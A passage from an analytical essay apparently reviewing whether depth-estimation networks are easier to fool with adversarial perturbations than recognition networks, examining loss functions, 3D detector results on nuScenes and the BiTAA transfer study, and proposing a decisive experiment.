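where T is the number of pixels and gᵢ is the logarithm of the predicted depth minus the logarithm of the true depth at pixel i. The subtracted term forgives most of any error that all pixels share. Take a flat wall 3 m away. If the attack doubles every depth, each g is 0.69, L is only 0.27, and the root-mean-square error is 3 m. If it doubles half the depths and halves the rest, the g values cancel in the second term, L is 0.69, and the root-mean-square error is 2.4 m. The attacker following this loss would prefer the second outcome by a wide margin, although the reported measure rates the first as worse. A second part of the loss compares neighbouring pixels and ignores a uniform shift completely. The 2.60 and 2.74 m in the table are therefore probably not the largest errors that a budget of 8/255 allows.

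### Ambiguity and learned assumptions

The oldest argument that depth is easier to attack than recognition is that a photograph does not determine distance, so a depth network has to rely on assumptions from its training data, which an attacker can exploit. The driving networks treat objects lower in the image as nearer, which is good evidence that such assumptions exist.

But learned assumptions can make depth estimates either easier or harder to attack. A network might fall back on a default, such as that surfaces in a certain part of the picture are usually 20 m away. It might also use a learned rule that turns a cue, such as a car's apparent height, into a distance. Perturbed pixels can change the cue but not the default. Suppose the estimate is a weighted average of the two, and an attack moves the cue's reading from 20 to 30 m. The estimate becomes 29 m if the cue has a weight of 0.9,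 but only 23 m if the weight is 0.3. A good estimator gives an ambiguous cue less weight, so ambiguity alone should make the estimate harder to move. That fits the results for the vertical flip, which the driving networks resisted because their default layout was so strong.

Ambiguity is a weaker explanation for the failures of stereo networks, because faint perturbations made them fail even in textured areas, where the two images contain the correct match. Ambiguity might add to a depth network's weakness, but networks are clearly fragile without it.

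### Continuous outputs

A small perturbation can shift a predicted distance without changing a label, because a label changes only when another category's score overtakes the current one. In the linear model, the largest possible shift is the budget times the sum of the absolute gradients. That sum was 368.64 m for the depth model in the first section, so a budget of 0.001 shifts the distance by 37 cm. Suppose a classifier's score for the right label leads by 2.0, and the absolute gradients of that lead also sum to 368.64. The same budget reduces the lead by only 0.37, so the label stays the same. Changing it takes a budget of about 0.0054, or 1.4 levels.

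The mathematics is sound, but a depth error must also pass a threshold before it does harm. An error of 37 cm in the distance to a car 20 m away will rarely matter. If harm begins at an error of 5 m, the attacker needs a budget of 0.0136, about three and a half levels, and the label is the easier target. With a different lead or different gradients, the order could reverse. The classifier's scores also change continuously, and only the last step, picking the highest score, hides small shifts.

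The argument therefore describes how people read the output more than how the network behaves. Researchers could test it by feeding the same features from one backbone to two depth heads, one that outputs metres and one that sorts distances into ten ranges. No one seems to have published such a comparison on perturbed images.

### Distant context, geometry and several views

Depth networks combine information from a wide area, so Wong and colleagues could partly remove a pedestrian by changing only the surrounding pixels. Silva and colleagues compared depth and classification more directly. On depth, attacking the attention weights did more damage than attacking the features (1.50 versus 1.44 m on the small backbone, 1.35 versus 1.07 m on the base one). On classification, the feature attack did more damage, changing 97.9% of one network's labels versus 86.4% for the attention attack. They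 conclude that depth depends on spatial relations among pixels, which attention carries.

That conclusion is reasonable, but it concerns which part of the network to attack. Segmentation followed the same pattern as depth, the gap on the small backbone was only 4%, and both versions did far less damage than attacking the depth head directly. Classifiers also use the whole image, since they have to reduce it to one label.

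Geometry makes depth estimates more vulnerable at long range, where the same small disparity error produces a much larger depth error than it would close to the camera. But the attacker still has to cause the disparity error.

Errors can also spread between views. In VGGT, a perturbed image can change the depth estimated for an untouched one. But extra views sometimes make a model more robust. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that when an attacker perturbed a single frame, detectors that also used earlier, clean frames failed less often. When the attacker perturbed successive frames, the errors could accumulate. The number of views an attacker controls probably matters more than whether the task is geometric.

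### Patterns that people do not see

In 2019, Mądry and other researchers proposed an explanation of adversarial perturbations that is not specific to depth. Images contain faint patterns that help to predict the right answer but that people do not notice or use. A network trained only for accuracy will learn these patterns, and a perturbation works by changing them so that they indicate a wrong answer. To support this, the researchers trained classifiers on perturbed images that carried the attacker's wrong labels. The classifiers still learned to recognize ordinary photographs, which they could not have done if the perturbations were meaningless noise.

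On this theory, depth is easier to attack than recognition only if such fragile patterns make up a larger share of the cues to distance than of the cues to object class. That is possible, because fine texture and slight haze both indicate distance and are easy to alter by changing pixel values a few levels. Nobody seems to have tested this. The matching experiment would be to train a new depth network on perturbed images paired with the attacker's false depth maps, then test it on clean scenes.

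Self-supervised backbones such as DINO, which learn from images without labels, pose a serious challenge to the theory. According to Kowalczuk and colleagues, Li, Wang, Guo and Wang found in 2023 that the patterns extracted from attacks on ordinary classifiers become largely useless in self-supervised learning. If the patterns were a real property of the images, we would expect them to help there too. Yet these backbones are no safer. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025), attacks cut segmentation scores by roughly three quarters for seven self-supervised backbones and for one trained with labels. Either the self-supervised networks depend on other fragile patterns or the theory leaves out part of the cause.

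### Detectors with and without a depth step

Self-driving research allows a more practical comparison. A camera-based 3D detector takes images from around a vehicle and outputs boxes with a category, position and size. Many first build a bird's-eye view, a grid of features seen from above. BEVDet and BEVDepth estimate each pixel's depth to decide where in the grid its features belong. DETR3D and PETR instead start from candidate objects in 3D and look up the matching image features, and BEVFormer fills its grid in a similar way. If depth estimation were the weak point, the detectors that skip it should be more robust to attack.

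Xie and colleagues attacked all of the detectors on nuScenes. The table shows the nuScenes detection score, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how accurately it describes them. The attacked score averages results for faint pixel perturbations and visible patches of several strengths.

| Detector | Estimates depth | Clean score | Attacked score | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
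| DETR3D | no | 0.422 | 0.176 | 42% |
| BEVFormer-Base | no | 0.413 | 0.159 | 38% |
| PETR, larger backbone | no | 0.455 | 0.153 | 34% |
| PETR, ResNet-50 | no | 0.367 | 0.119 | 33% |
| BEVDepth, ResNet-101 | yes | 0.417 | 0.153 | 37% |
| BEVDepth, ResNet-50 | yes | 0.406 | 0.149 | 37% |
| BEVDet, ResNet-101 | yes | 0.386 | 0.127 | 33% |
| BEVDet, ResNet-50 | yes | 0.377 | 0.107 | 28% |

The two groups' results overlap. DETR3D kept the largest share of its clean score and BEVDet the smallest, but both versions of BEVDepth kept more than both versions of PETR. Xie and colleagues write only that methods without depth estimation "have the potential" to be more robust, and their data support no stronger claim. The detectors also differ in image size, backbone and training. The shares are approximate because the clean scores come from the full validation set and the attacked ones from a small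 subset.

Comparing BEVDepth with BEVDet is more informative because their designs are similar, but BEVDepth learns depth from laser measurements during training. With the same ResNet-50 backbone, BEVDepth scored 8% higher on clean images and 40% higher under attack. Inaccurate depth seems to make a detector fragile, and accurate depth seems to remove much of that disadvantage.

The same study attacked the detectors' predictions of both object category and position. Detectors with a bird's-eye view were no more robust than single-image detectors to attacks on category, but tended to be more robust to attacks on position. A network's design can therefore protect its geometry without protecting its recognition, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that geometry is easier to attack.

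Newer work adds little to this comparison. *SABER* (2025), which builds adversarial 3D objects, summarizes the early studies as finding that bird's-eye views and multiple frames generally help, but does not repeat their experiments. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) covers models that also receive radar, which measures distance directly. Stronger blur on the camera images worsened both detection and depth estimates in the tested models, so radar apparently does not protect depth estimates from degraded images. However, blur is visible and not optimized to fool the model, so this result provides little evidence about faint perturbations.

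### Attacks that pass between detection and depth

Zhang, Zhou and Yin (2025) tested in *BiTAA* whether attacks on recognition also damage depth estimation, and vice versa. They altered a 3D model of a car, rendered it from several viewpoints and ran three object detectors and three depth networks on the images. Attacks computed only against the detectors raised the depth networks' absolute relative error by 17.1% on average. Attacks computed only against the depth networks lowered the detectors' average precision, a standard accuracy score, by 5.6%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer about three times as strongly from detection to depth as from depth to detection.

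The threefold difference between depth and detection comes from comparing a 17.1% rise in depth error with a 5.6% fall in detection accuracy. The detectors' clean score in the paper's main comparison is 74.7%, so a 5.6% fall is about 4.2 points. Measured as error, the detectors go from 25.3% to about 29.5%, a relative increase of 16.5%, which is nearly the same as the increase for depth.

The paper's other results suggest the opposite. In its comparison with older methods, five attacks designed for detectors raised the depth error by only 0.3% on average, from 0.1878 to 0.1883. Three attacks designed for depth lowered the detection score by 21%, from 74.7% to 59.2%. Zhang, Zhou and Yin do not reconcile the two sets of results. Their combined attack, which targets depth, raised the depth error by 5.9%, about a third of the increase they report elsewhere for attacks that ignore depth. The paper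 also gives two detection scores for the combined attack, 15.03% in a table and 6.05% in the text.

These perturbations are also not faint. The altered renderings had an LPIPS distance of about 0.54 from the originals, similar to the ruined renderings in the splatting attacks. *BiTAA* shows that one alteration can fool a detector and bias a depth estimate at once. The attacker can choose the direction and size of the depth shift, but the paper does not establish which task is easier to attack.

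### What would settle it

Depth networks do fail at perturbation budgets that people rarely notice, and the same disparity error does produce a larger depth error at long range. The claim that depth fails *more easily* than recognition is less well supported, because it relies on comparing accuracy with distance error and on studies whose attacks differ too much in strength. Evidence from shared backbones suggests that attacks at 8/255 already break every task, so results at that budget can't show which task is easier to attack.

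A decisive experiment would instead look for the smallest perturbation that makes each task fail. Researchers could freeze one backbone and train two heads on the same photographs of a road with a car ahead, one to recognize the car and the other to estimate its distance. For each photograph, they would raise the perturbation budget one level at a time, starting at 1/255, until each head failed. Every attack would use the same number of steps and restarts, and a loss suited to the failure being tested. If both heads failed at the first level, they could perturb only some of the pixels.

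The main difficulty is choosing equally serious failures for the two tasks. One solution is to compare their effects on a simple braking program in a simulator. A missed car and a car placed too far away both make the program brake late, so either could count as a failure if the vehicle hits the car above a chosen speed.

Variations of the experiment could distinguish between these arguments. If a head that sorts distances into ranges were much harder to attack than one that outputs metres, the continuous output would be part of the cause. If adding a second camera view, perturbed within the same budget, made depth as hard to attack as recognition, the ambiguity of a single view would be part of the cause. Repeating the test on several backbones would show whether any difference comes from the depth task or from the features of one network.
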